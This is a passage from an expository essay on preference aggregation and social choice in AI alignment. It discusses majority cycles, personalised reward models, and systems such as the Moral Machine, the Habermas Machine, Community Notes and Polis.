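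Cycles may be more common when the "voters" are criteria instead of people. Boehmer and Schaar built elections from 12 indicators of the quality of life in different cities, treating each as a voter. Only 37% of these elections had a Condorcet winner, because the indicators often conflict. For example, big cities tend to have more health care but also more pollution. Developers who combine scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness face a similar problem, so they can't take much reassurance from evidence about national elections.

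### If real cycles are rare

A model that can never show a cycle can still be correct when it reports a consistent majority relation. If a population's majority preferences form a cycle on 1% of prompts, the model will be correct to report consistency on the other 99%. But the only reason to trust those reports is the 1% figure, which someone has to establish from other data.

A more flexible model, such as the earlier example that detects 60% of real cycles and no false ones, adds a little information. If it shows no cycle for a prompt, the chance that there is one falls from 1% to 0.4%. If cycles were as common as missing Condorcet winners are in small internet polls (roughly 26%), the same result would lower the chance to about 12%. Using a flexible model instead of a rigid one therefore helps more where cycles are fairly common than where they are rare.

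The model can get the ranking wrong even if there is no cycle. In the survey for Germany's 2013 election, 799 respondents rated the Christian Democrats above the Social Democrats and 772 did the opposite. A model that got this preference backwards for 14 of the 799 would reverse the majority and name the Social Democrats as the Condorcet winner. The majority relation would have no cycles before or after the error, so checking for cycles would not reveal it.

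## Telling structure in people from structure in the model

A fitted profile may have no cycles because of people's preferences or because of the model, and we can't tell which from the fitted profile alone. Political scientists have argued for decades over a similar problem with roll-call votes, the recorded yes-or-no votes of members of the US Congress.

In *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, Poole and Rosenthal (1990) fitted a model called D-NOMINATE to about 10.4 million individual votes from 1789 to 1985. The model gives each legislator an ideal point and each roll call two points, one for each outcome. Legislators in the model usually vote for the nearer outcome, with some random error. One dimension accounted for about 80% of the votes, and a second added about three percentage points. In the Senate, a third dimension added only one more point and required 77,479 extra parameters.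 Poole and Rosenthal acknowledged that no theory fixed the number of dimensions in advance.

In *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes*, Heckman and Snyder (1996) applied a different statistical model to congressional votes and found more dimensions, too many for the median voter model to describe Congress. So the number of dimensions seemed to depend at least partly on the method.

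### How two parties can look like one dimension

Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, tested the method on artificial legislatures whose true number of dimensions they knew. Each legislature had 101 members in two parties. The researchers drew the members' ideal points from two bell curves, one per party, in a space of one to 20 dimensions, and moved the parties apart on at most four of them. The members then voted on 525 proposals, and the researchers analysed the votes with W-NOMINATE, a method from the same family as Poole and Rosenthal's.

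They measured fit by how much the model reduces errors compared with guessing that everyone votes with the majority. If a vote splits 60 to 40, that guess makes 40 errors. A model that misclassifies ten members makes 30 fewer errors, a 75% reduction.

When the parties did not differ, a one-dimensional model fitted well only if the true number of dimensions was small. When the parties were far enough apart, it fitted well and extra dimensions barely improved the fit, whether the true number was one, seven or fifteen. A gap of three standard deviations was enough to produce results like the real Senate's. By the researchers' comparison, even the Senate of 1959 to 1961, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War, had a gap of about three or four standard deviations.

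A calculation shows why this happens. Suppose members' positions within each party have a variance of 1 in each of 15 dimensions, and the party centres are four units apart on four of them. The centres are then eight units apart in a straight line, which adds 16 to the variance in that direction. That direction has 55% of the total variance (17 out of 31), and each of the other 14 has about 3%. Disagreements in those 14 directions are as large as they would be without the gap between the parties, but each makes up a smaller share of the total.

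Those smaller disagreements can still decide votes. If 51 of the 101 members belong to one party and vote together, they determine the result. On a question that splits the party, the result depends on disagreements that the one-dimensional summary leaves out.

Aldrich and colleagues therefore suggest analysing each party separately. In their simulations, this came close to the true number of dimensions even when the parties were far apart. In the real Senate from 1945 to 2010, the number of dimensions appeared to fall when all senators were analysed together, but there was little sign of a fall when the parties were analysed separately. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that if party explains all the systematic voting and the rest is random, separate analysis could make noise look like extra dimensions.

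The choice of votes matters too. In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl analysed votes from 1955 to 2008 and found that complex voting patterns were normal within individual bills, but they found fewer dimensions when they combined votes across bills. Rovny and Marks (2016) similarly argue in *Issues and Dimensions* that opinion surveys produce very different estimates because they cover different issues. A reward model trained on all prompts at once is closer to the combined analysis, so it could make users look simpler than separate models for, say, political and medical prompts would.

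### Predicting hidden answers

A better test than fit is whether extra dimensions help predict answers left out of the fitting. Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, hid 10% of individual answers, fitted models with zero to 25 dimensions to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. A model with zero dimensions makes the same prediction for everyone on a given question. They concluded that one dimension was enough for both the Senate of 2005 to 2007 and 2,054 respondents to a 2012 election survey.

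They also consider whether the model itself produced this result. They argue that such models can find many dimensions where they exist, because similar models of Netflix ratings can use 30 or 60 dimensions before extra ones make predictions worse. This comparison is useful but not decisive, because the survey had only 28 questions and Netflix had thousands of films. They partly address this with simulations in which the method recovered the true number of dimensions from datasets about as large as theirs.

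Marble and Tyler distinguish the number of dimensions from "constraint," meaning how well the shared dimensions predict individual answers. One dimension raised prediction accuracy by about 20 percentage points for senators, to nearly 90%, but only from about 62% to 69% for survey respondents. So one dimension can be the best summary of the public's answers and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

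This helps reconcile their result with the ballot data, in which voters' rankings are almost never single-peaked. It also matters for a jury of reward models, because a fitted jury that contains only the shared dimension leaves out people's idiosyncratic preferences. If those preferences are unrelated from person to person, they largely average out in a big electorate, but they can change the result in a small group.

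### Separating shared from personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues apply a similar held-out test to personalised reward models. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, writes each user's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is user u's personal departure from it. If V contains the basis rewards and e(x, y) is the embedding of response y to prompt x, the user's score is

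s_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

The weights may be negative, and training penalises the shared part and the departures separately. After training, the researchers set every δ_u to zero and measure how much accuracy changes.

They used two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM. Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries. They used 200 who had at least 50 usable comparisons in English, with a median of 225. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. They used 1,029 of them, with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each.

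On Community Alignment, the personal departures contributed −0.07 percentage points (plus or minus 0.19) to accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero. Eldagla and colleagues also found no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or among the 37 with at least 250. In both datasets, a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices about as well as a reward fitted to somebody else did.

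Personal departures did not help with new users either. The researchers trained the shared parts on 140 users, then learned only a departure for each of the other 60.

| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy with the shared reward only | Accuracy with a personal departure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

When Eldagla and colleagues planted a signal in PRISM, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which shows that the method can find some personal differences. They chose one direction in the embedding space, removed the existing preference along it, and split users into two groups that favoured opposite ends. Personal rewards predicted 88% of choices in this test, and a single shared reward predicted 57%. So about 15 comparisons per user were enough to recover a difference of this kind.

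But the planted difference was strong, and two opposed groups can never produce a cycle. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method would recover the kind of disagreement that causes cycles. Such disagreement also affects accuracy so little that personal rewards could capture it without measurably improving accuracy.

Eldagla and colleagues caution that their null result does not show that individual differences are absent. The embeddings come from an existing reward model trained to give each response one score for all users, so they may lack features that matter only to some users. Restricting Community Alignment to English may also have removed some cultural differences.

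### Agreement without a domain restriction

If fitted users are nearly identical, their preferences are easy to combine because they hardly disagree. This doesn't depend on the profile being single-peaked or single-crossing, or on the number of basis rewards. A model with 20 basis rewards can produce cycles, but it won't if every user mixes the rewards in almost the same way.

How similar users' preferences must be depends on the responses they compare. A user disagrees with the shared preference between two responses only if their personal departure from the shared reward outweighs the gap between the two shared scores. Suppose the shared reward gives responses A, B and C scores of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and no user's departure changes any gap by more than 0.5. The smallest shared gap is 0.8, so every user ranks the responses ABC. If the shared scores are instead 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, departures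 of the same size can produce all six rankings.

A majority cycle must contradict the shared ranking on at least one pair of responses. On that pair, most users' departures from the shared reward must outweigh the gap between the two responses' shared rewards. Nearly identical users can therefore still produce a cycle, but only if it includes two responses with almost equal shared rewards, as could happen when a jury votes on answers of similar quality.

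Unanimity among fitted models can also greatly exaggerate how much people agree. On Community Alignment, the shared reward predicted about two thirds of people's held-out choices, but a jury of nearly identical models would still vote almost unanimously on most pairs. The remaining third of the choices may be noise or real disagreement, but the jury's votes wouldn't reflect either.

### An error that made everyone agree

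A programming mistake can produce the same unanimity. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code Bose and colleagues released for LoRe stored the chosen response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list. The rejected response therefore reached the reward model with brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. The model could identify the chosen response by its formatting, without learning anything about what people liked.

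Correcting the mistake cut held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the level of the pretrained reward model. The held-out data contained the same clue, so testing on it had not revealed the mistake. The mistake had also made all of LoRe's basis rewards converge on the one direction that distinguished the two formats. Since LoRe's weights are non-negative and sum to one, identical basis rewards give every user the same ranking. A jury of these models would have ranked everything the same way, and the 98% accuracy would have made that agreement look well founded.

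A developer could catch this mistake by processing the same text once as a chosen response and once as a rejected one, then checking that the embeddings match.

### Studies that do find gains

Bose and colleagues did report that personalisation with LoRe improved accuracy and generalised better to new users. According to Eldagla and colleagues, however, LoRe's developers said in private correspondence that the formatting mistake had affected their published accuracies. In the corrected comparison on Community Alignment, LoRe had largely memorised its training data, predicting 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of held-out ones, about three points below the pretrained reward model.

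The clearer gains come from data where researchers built in the differences, such as Kim and Kim's simulated user types and the Reddit summaries on which PAL did well. These gains are much weaker evidence of how widely real people differ when they answer freely.

### Testing the raw rankings

The most direct check is to look for structure in the original rankings, without the learned model. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind for AI benchmarks, in which the alternatives are language models and the voters are metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length. The data cover more than 20 language models on 57 exam subjects.

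They tested each profile for three restrictions that are sufficient for a consistent majority ranking, given an odd number of voters where needed:

- The profile is single-peaked.
- The profile is group-separable, which means that any set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one whole group above the other.
- No two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

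Of 198,702 profiles, 93.65% had a consistent majority ranking, compared with 66.64% of random profiles of the same sizes. But the amount of structure depended heavily on which metrics were used as voters. The table shows the results for profiles with three metrics.

| Metrics that vote | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy metrics, one efficiency metric | 82.39% | 99.94% |
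| One accuracy metric, two efficiency metrics | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics are slightly different ways of checking whether an answer is correct, so they nearly always agree. This agreement makes their profiles single-peaked, as it would for nearly identical fitted users. Structure became much less common when the metrics measured different things.

Tie-breaking can also create structure. For these figures, Gordienko and colleagues broke ties alphabetically. If two models tie on several metrics, that rule makes all of those metrics rank the two in the same order. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with reverse alphabetical and random tie-breaking.

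When a profile meets none of the three restrictions, they recommend computing the majority relation directly. If it contains a cycle, one can look for a Condorcet winner or, failing that, the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. This order makes sense because the majority ranking is often consistent even when no restriction is met. On 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, only four profiles met a restriction, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking and another 21 had a Condorcet winner.

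The same test would work on people's judgments of AI responses if everyone in a group ranked the same responses. A developer could then run it on the raw rankings and the fitted ones. If 10% of the raw profiles and 90% of the fitted profiles were single-peaked, most of the structure would have come from the model.

### Testing the fitted model

Researchers have published versions of several other checks, but most would need to be adapted to test whether a personalised reward model removes cycles.

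| Check | Published version | Proposed extension |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse groups separately | Aldrich and colleagues, for political parties | Groups of annotators, or kinds of prompt |
| Vary the rank and the limits on weights | Eldagla and colleagues, for predictive accuracy | Count how majorities change |
| Plant a known disagreement | Eldagla and colleagues, for two opposed groups | Plant a majority cycle |
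| Compare majorities before and after fitting | Liu, Chen and Yan, for AI judges and a rank-two approximation; Nasipuri and colleagues, for one shared reward | Personalised models of people |

Varying the rank and the weights can show whether a model's equations are removing cycles. With two basis rewards and simplex weights, no fitted profile can contain a cycle. If cycles appear when the developer adds a third basis reward or allows negative weights, the earlier restriction may have been removing them, or they may be noise. If none appear at any setting, people's preferences may contain no cycles, or training may be removing them.

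The comparison should use rankings rather than the learned vectors. Eldagla and colleagues point out that in their model, very different basis rewards can give every user exactly the same scores. When they fitted the model separately to two halves of their Community Alignment users, the shared vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.92. Two fits with quite different vectors can therefore imply nearly the same majorities.

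Planting a cycle would show how often training loses one. The experiment could adapt Eldagla and colleagues' method as follows:

1. Choose a plane in the embedding space of real responses and remove the existing preferences within it.
2. Divide users into three equal groups whose preferences point in directions 120 degrees apart in that plane.
3. Calculate the majorities that these preferences imply, and list every set of three responses with a cycle.
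4. Generate noisy choices, with as many per user as the real dataset has, and train the model on them.
5. Count how many of the planted cycles remain in the fitted profile.

For the test to be fair, the model needs enough basis rewards to represent the planted preferences. With signed weights, two can represent the planted plane, but a third is necessary if users also share a liking for something outside it, such as accuracy. The developer should also vary the strength of the planted preferences, because real ones may be weaker. If users choose their preferred response 80% of the time, this noise alone shrinks a majority of two thirds to 60%.

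A second artificial population, with more than half the users in one group, would have no cycles, so any that appeared in the model would be false and would show how often it produces them. If the model preserves a real cycle with probability d and produces a false one with probability f, then finding no cycle in the model multiplies the odds that the real population has none by (1 − f)/(1 − d). With f at 5%, this factor is 1.19 when d is 20%, which is almost no evidence, and 9.5 when d is 90%.

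Planted preferences may differ from real ones in ways that matter, so a developer would also want to compare real majorities with those the fitted model predicts. This requires people who have compared every pair within some sets of three responses. The developer would keep those comparisons out of training, fit the model to the same people's other answers, and check whether its predicted majorities match those in the held-out comparisons.

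Some mismatches between the fitted and raw majorities would occur by chance. To estimate how many, the developer could split the people randomly into two halves and count how often the halves' raw majorities differ. This overstates the effect of chance, because each half is smaller than the whole group. If the fitted majorities still differ from the raw ones more often than the halves differ from each other, the model is probably changing the result. The same split helps identify real cycles, since a cycle that appears in both halves is much less likely to be an accident of who took part.

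## Systems that combine people's values through learned models

A system's published design often shows whether it could lose a majority cycle, even before anyone tests it on planted preferences. Some of the designs below remove cycles before any vote, some leave them for the voting rule to handle, and some never hold the kind of vote that could produce one.

### The Moral Machine voting system

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups it should hit. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to build a system that makes such choices. It works in four steps:

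1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes, 13 to a session.
2. A statistical model learns a list of weights, β, for each voter.
3. The system averages all 1.3 million lists into one.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, it scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

Twenty-three numbers describe each outcome: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are in total, and how many there are of each of 20 kinds (such as elderly man, female doctor or dog). A voter's utility for outcome x is β·x plus random noise. The noise is scaled so that the voter picks x over y with probability Φ(β·(x − y)), where Φ is the bell-curve share used earlier for normal populations.

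The main argument for averaging is speed. A full vote among ten outcomes would require the share of voters who hold each of 3,628,800 rankings, and under this model even one of those shares can be hard to compute. A car in an emergency has a fraction of a second to decide. Averaging is done once, in advance, so the car only has to compute one short sum per outcome. The linear form also makes it practical to fit 1.3 million separate models, because the fitting routine can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

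### Swap dominance

After averaging, the system has one set of weights, but the noise remains, so the model still produces a spread of rankings for any set of outcomes. Noothigattu and colleagues treat that spread as society's votes and prove that the choice of voting rule makes little difference.

The proof uses a relation called swap dominance. Alternative A swap-dominates B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. The theorem also covers the Luce model, in which each ranking's share is easier to work out. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, the shares are as follows.

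| Ranking with A above B | Share | After exchanging A and B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 38.1% | BAC | 22.9% |
| ACB | 19.0% | BCA | 5.7% |
| CAB | 9.5% | CBA | 4.8% |

A swap-dominates B because the share on the left is larger in every row. For the same reason, A and B both swap-dominate C.

Suppose some voting rule chose B from these votes and rejected A, and that 15.2% of the voters then switched from ABC to BAC, 13.3% from ACB to BCA and 4.8% from CAB to CBA. Each switch raises B and lowers A, so B still wins and A still loses under any rule where gaining support never hurts an alternative. But the new votes are the old ones with A and B swapped, so a rule that treats all alternatives alike must now choose A and reject B, which is a contradiction.

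The argument applies to plurality, the Borda count, Copeland's rule and most other familiar methods. Under instant runoff, gaining support can make an alternative lose, but A still wins here because it has more first places than B or C in every round. In the averaged model, the outcome with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others, so it is a winner under all these rules. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that the choice is stable under Borda or Copeland, meaning that the winner from a long list also wins on any shorter version of the list that still includes it.

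*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* concludes that which rule to use and how to compute it are both "moot" questions. This is true of the averaged model, but it tells us little about the voters. In Condorcet's profile, a third of the voters hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Neither A nor B swap-dominates the other, since ABC is more common than BAC but BCA is more common than ACB. No single set of average weights with independent noise can produce that profile, but the 1.3 million separate models could, because they have 23 dimensions and weights of either sign. Majority cycles become impossible only when the system averages the models, replacing a varied population with noise around one average voter. That replacement is an assumption about the population, and the averaged model agrees with the majority only if voters are spread suitably around the average, as in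 a normal distribution.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a mixture of several models as a more accurate summary, but note that their theory of swap dominance would not apply to it. A mixture of three models could again produce Condorcet's cycle.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The main test compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over the separate fitted models, on 3,000 simulated dilemmas. The two choices matched 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. With two outcomes, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the averaged model's choice differed from that of the majority of fitted models in about one dilemma in fifty. Some of those mismatches may come from the sampling used to estimate the vote.

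This is good evidence that averaging loses little compared with counting the fitted voters' ballots. It doesn't show whether cycles occur, because the Borda count produces a winner either way, and it can't show that the fitted voters resemble the real ones. Noothigattu and colleagues say they don't know what the actual 1.3 million people would choose if they voted on a given set of outcomes.

The individual models may be inaccurate, because the average voter answered only about 14 questions and each model has 23 weights to learn from them. In simulations with only ten weights, the models led to the right group choice 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100. A separate simulation tested the averaging step alone and reached 93.9%, but it drew voters from a normally distributed population, the case in which averaging works best. The researchers point to later work that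 estimates all voters' weights together, and to a food-donation project in Pittsburgh where some participants answered as many as 100 questions and the models predicted about 90% of their choices.

Averaging also gives more influence to people with larger score gaps. Suppose two voters each score outcome x above outcome y by 1, and a third scores y above x by 3. The first two would each choose x 84% of the time and the third almost never would, so x would get 56% of the vote on average. But y's average score is higher by 0.33, so the system picks y. A large gap reflects how consistently a voter chooses one outcome over the other, not how much they care, and with so few answers per voter, that consistency may be partly luck.

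### Other kinds of dominance

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extended the theory to two weaker relations. Under majority dominance, A dominates B if at least as many voters prefer A to B as prefer B to A. Under position dominance, A dominates B if, for every k, at least as many voters rank A in their top k as rank B there.

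Pairwise majority and positional dominance can give different results. If four voters rank ABC, two BAC, three BCA and two CAB, then A beats B by six votes to five. But B dominates A by position, because B has five first places to A's four, and nine voters put B in their top two while eight put A there.

When voters may hold any rankings, seven well-known rules, including Kemeny's, can select one alternative but not another that ties or beats it. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that these rules all select the same winners if the voting model is "compatible", and they present this as a way round many of the impossibility results in voting theory. For majority dominance, though, a compatible model is one in which the majority relation is already a ranking, perhaps with ties, for every set of alternatives, so the theorem assumes that there are no cycles. They show that this assumption holds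 when each alternative's utility is an independent random draw from one of several standard families, such as the normal. This is again a model of one average voter with noise. If voters differ in how much weight they give to sparing pedestrians, someone who likes one outcome that spares them will tend to like others that do, and the draws are no longer independent.

### How much a minority gets

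Another objection concerns whose values prevail when aggregation works without difficulty. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied the averaging step in a population of two groups. Everyone in a group has the same weights, and both groups' weight vectors have length 1. The difference between the two outcomes in a pair is equally likely to point in any direction, so the share of pairs on which the groups disagree is the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees.

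The averaged vector lies between the two groups' vectors and closer to the majority's. The minority gets its way on a disputed pair with probability

angle between the average and the majority ÷ angle between the two groups.

The table applies this formula to minorities of three sizes.

| Angle between groups | Pairs in dispute | Won by a 10% minority | Won by a 30% minority | Won by a 40% minority |
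|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 8.7% | 28.3% | 39.0% |
| 90° | 50% | 7.0% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| 120° | 67% | 4.8% | 21.1% | 34.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 25.5% |

The minority always gets less than its proportional share, and it loses most when the groups disagree most.

Strategic voting makes this worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own report so that the average matches its true preferences exactly. In any stable outcome where each group settles on a single report, the majority therefore wins every disputed case. If the groups have nearly opposite preferences and are close in size, no such outcome exists, and each group continues to have reasons to change its report. For a 30% minority, this happens when the angle between the two groups' preference vectors is about 155 degrees or more. Visitors to the Moral Machine were probably not voting strategically,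 but they might if they knew that real cars would follow the result.

Two groups of this kind can't produce a majority cycle, so the complaint would stand even if the averaged model represented every majority perfectly. A majority vote on each pair would give the minority nothing, so averaging is more generous to the minority when people report their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues find the same drawback in taking the median of each weight, which removes the incentive to lie but lets the majority win every time. Random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and follows that person's preferences, gives the minority its exact share and gives nobody a reason to lie, but many people would object to deciding life-and-death questions by lottery.

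### The Habermas Machine

Unlike voters in the Moral Machine system, people who use the Habermas Machine are asked whether they approve of the result. The system was built at Google DeepMind to help small groups find common ground. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

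Each participant privately writes a short opinion. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions. A smaller reward model then reads one participant's opinion at a time and predicts how that participant would rank the 16 candidates. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several winning statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the system uses the Schulze method again to choose one. Participants then criticise the chosen statement, the system drafts revisions, and the participants vote again.

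The Schulze method handles cycles by comparing chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its weakest majority, and X finishes above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than any from Y to X. The method also keeps several near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Because it names a winner (or a tie) for any set of rankings, its result doesn't show whether the rankings contained a cycle. If five people ranked 16 statements at random, about 39 of the 560 groups of three statements would be cyclic on average. Rankings of statements drafted to please everyone are far from random, so the real number is probably much lower, but the article doesn't report it.

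None of the three routes to artificial ease clearly applies. The reward model is a language model with 1.4 billion parameters that takes a person's own words as input, so its predicted rankings are not restricted by a small set of user weights. The system also assumes no particular population. The remaining risk is that training left the reward model predicting nearly the same ranking for everyone, in which case the simulated election combined five nearly identical rankings.

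The researchers trained the reward model on participants' rankings of statements. According to a LessWrong post, *Habermas Machine*, the paper's supplement measures how well the model predicts both individual rankings and the group's combined ranking. It did significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that received only instructions, and Gemini did better than chance. This makes it less likely that the reward model predicts the same ranking for everyone, but its predictions may still depend largely on which statements are generally popular, which would also be enough to beat chance. Giving the model another participant's opinion and measuring how much its accuracy falls would show how much it relies on individual opinions rather than general popularity.

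People's own judgments provide the main evidence, and they don't depend on the reward model at all:

- Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants with some training and a bonus for winning, not professionals.
- They preferred revised statements to the initial ones in 64% to 68% of cases.
- Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares on either side of a question, rose by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.
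- Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such rise.

To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers placed opinions and statements on a line between agreement and disagreement in an embedding space. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. The researchers used this learned line only for measurement, not to choose the winning statement.

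These results support the claim that small groups will endorse statements written for them, and that the process often moves their views closer together. They don't show that the participants' values were compatible from the start. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that someone may endorse a statement as the fair outcome of a discussion without agreeing with all of it. The system also writes the options that participants consider, and a group that agrees on a carefully worded paragraph might still be deeply divided over three actual policies.

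A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other component to how strongly people endorsed the statements. It also warns that the reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or hold unusual views. With five voters, one wrong prediction could easily change the winner. The essay suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

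### Agreement across a divide

Community Notes and Polis also place people in a learned space, but they use it to find what people on different sides have in common.

In Community Notes, readers on the social network X rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core formula in the system's public code predicts reader u's rating of note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

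Here μ is a general level, i_u is how generous the reader is, and i_n is how helpful the note seems to readers regardless of viewpoint. The last term multiplies the reader's and the note's positions on a learned viewpoint line. The fitting procedure finds the line that best explains who disagrees with whom, without anyone labeling readers as left or right. In the core model, a note needs an i_n of about 0.4 to count as helpful.

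For example, suppose μ is 0.2, i_u is 0 for everyone, and 90 readers are at +1 on the line and 10 are at −1.

| | i_n | f_n | Rating at +1 | Rating at −1 | Average of 100 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Note Q | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

P has the higher average because most readers share its viewpoint. Q has the higher i_n, and only Q passes. Training penalises large values of i_n more heavily than large viewpoint numbers, so the model attributes a note's popularity to viewpoint where possible.

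This formula rules out majority cycles. A reader's ranking of the notes depends only on a single number, f_u, which enters linearly, so the fitted preferences are single-crossing, as they are with two basis rewards. The values of i_n rank the notes as a reader with f_u = 0 would. But Community Notes judges each note against a threshold and doesn't need pairwise majorities, so the absence of cycles doesn't make its task easier.

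The single line matters more for the claim that a note has support from people with different points of view. Suppose readers also divide by country, but the line captures only party. A note could please 70% of the readers at each end of the line while nearly everyone in one country rejects it, and the formula would still count it as broadly accepted. The ratings support the narrower claim that the note's appeal doesn't depend on the main division among raters.

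In Polis, a tool for public consultations, participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes how such platforms group participants by shared opinions and highlight points of consensus and division. Polis uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the votes vary most. It plots each participant on the resulting map and divides the map into a few clusters. To find consensus between clusters, it estimates the share of each cluster that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares.

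Suppose one cluster has 900 people and another has 100. If 95% of the large cluster and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 87.5% support overall but a consensus score of only 0.19. A statement with 70% support in both clusters scores 0.49.

Polis takes these shares from people's votes and uses the map only to group people into clusters. That makes it harder for the model to produce false agreement. If a statement splits people along a third direction that the map leaves out, the split still lowers the share in every cluster. But the map can hide who the losers are. The 30% who reject the second statement could be a single community that the map has scattered across both clusters. Like Community Notes, Polis has no pairwise contests between statements, so finding consensus is no evidence that the same people could rank a set of competing policies without a cycle.

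### Aggregating impacts

In August 2026 Ariel Procaccia, who had worked on the Moral Machine system, and three colleagues proposed to aggregate people's preferences over what an AI system does to their welfare. In Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, each question put to the system is a choice between two responses, which the vector α describes as a difference in features. Person n's utility is linear in those features, with weights θ_n. A system with weights θ picks the first response with probability σ(α·θ), where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. Its impact vector is

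ψ = the average over all questions of α · (σ(α·θ) − ½),

and person n's welfare, compared with a system that tosses a coin, is θ_n · ψ.

Working with the system's impact is attractive because welfare is a linear function of impact, whereas it is a complicated function of the system's weights. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the best one is a routine optimisation problem, and a designer can add conditions such as "nobody ends up worse off than with a coin flip".

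Suppose a system faces two questions equally often, with feature differences (2, 0) and (0, 2). The system's impact can then be any point in the square where both coordinates run from −0.5 to 0.5. Lena's weights are (3, 1), and Marc and Nils each have weights (−1, 0.5).

| Rule | Impact | Lena's welfare | Marc's and Nils's, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
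| Maximise the total with nobody below zero | (0.25, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| A random person decides | (−0.17, 0.5) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| A majority decides each question | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A system that maximises the total can't produce a cycle, because totals are numbers and can always be ranked. This ease comes from the rule, which uses the strength of people's preferences, whereas Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. Majority voting can still produce cycles in the same embedding space if it has two or more features.

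Suppose a system follows the majority on each question separately, and the majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the system faces these three choices equally often, whatever a person gains from getting A instead of B and B instead of C, they lose from getting C instead of A. The impact on every person is therefore zero, as it would be if the system tossed a coin. A designer who looked only at the impact vector could not tell a population whose strong majority preferences form a cycle from one that was indifferent.

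Linear utilities make it easier to find a voting rule that is both strategy-proof and unanimous. A rule is unanimous if it follows people's preferences whenever those preferences are identical. In richer domains, classical theorems show that random dictatorship is the only rule with both properties. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with linear utilities, deciding each question by majority also qualifies, as does any other vote in which extra support never hurts an option. They acknowledge that this result depends on the linear assumption, which restricts the domain of preferences, so the guarantee holds only as far as people's real preferences are linear.

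They also prove that a single set of weights can match the average impact of a random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as one likes, so a developer doesn't need to store a model for every person. If the questions in training match those in use, ordinary pooled training has the same impact as a system that answers each question by copying a randomly chosen annotator. This equality holds on average over all questions, so a shared reward can still reverse a preference that every user holds, as in the earlier example.

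The empirical part uses human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. On the Community Alignment dataset, with 2,387 annotators and 15 features, total-welfare maximisation, pooled training and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a coin flip would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare removed those losses but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of that reduction.

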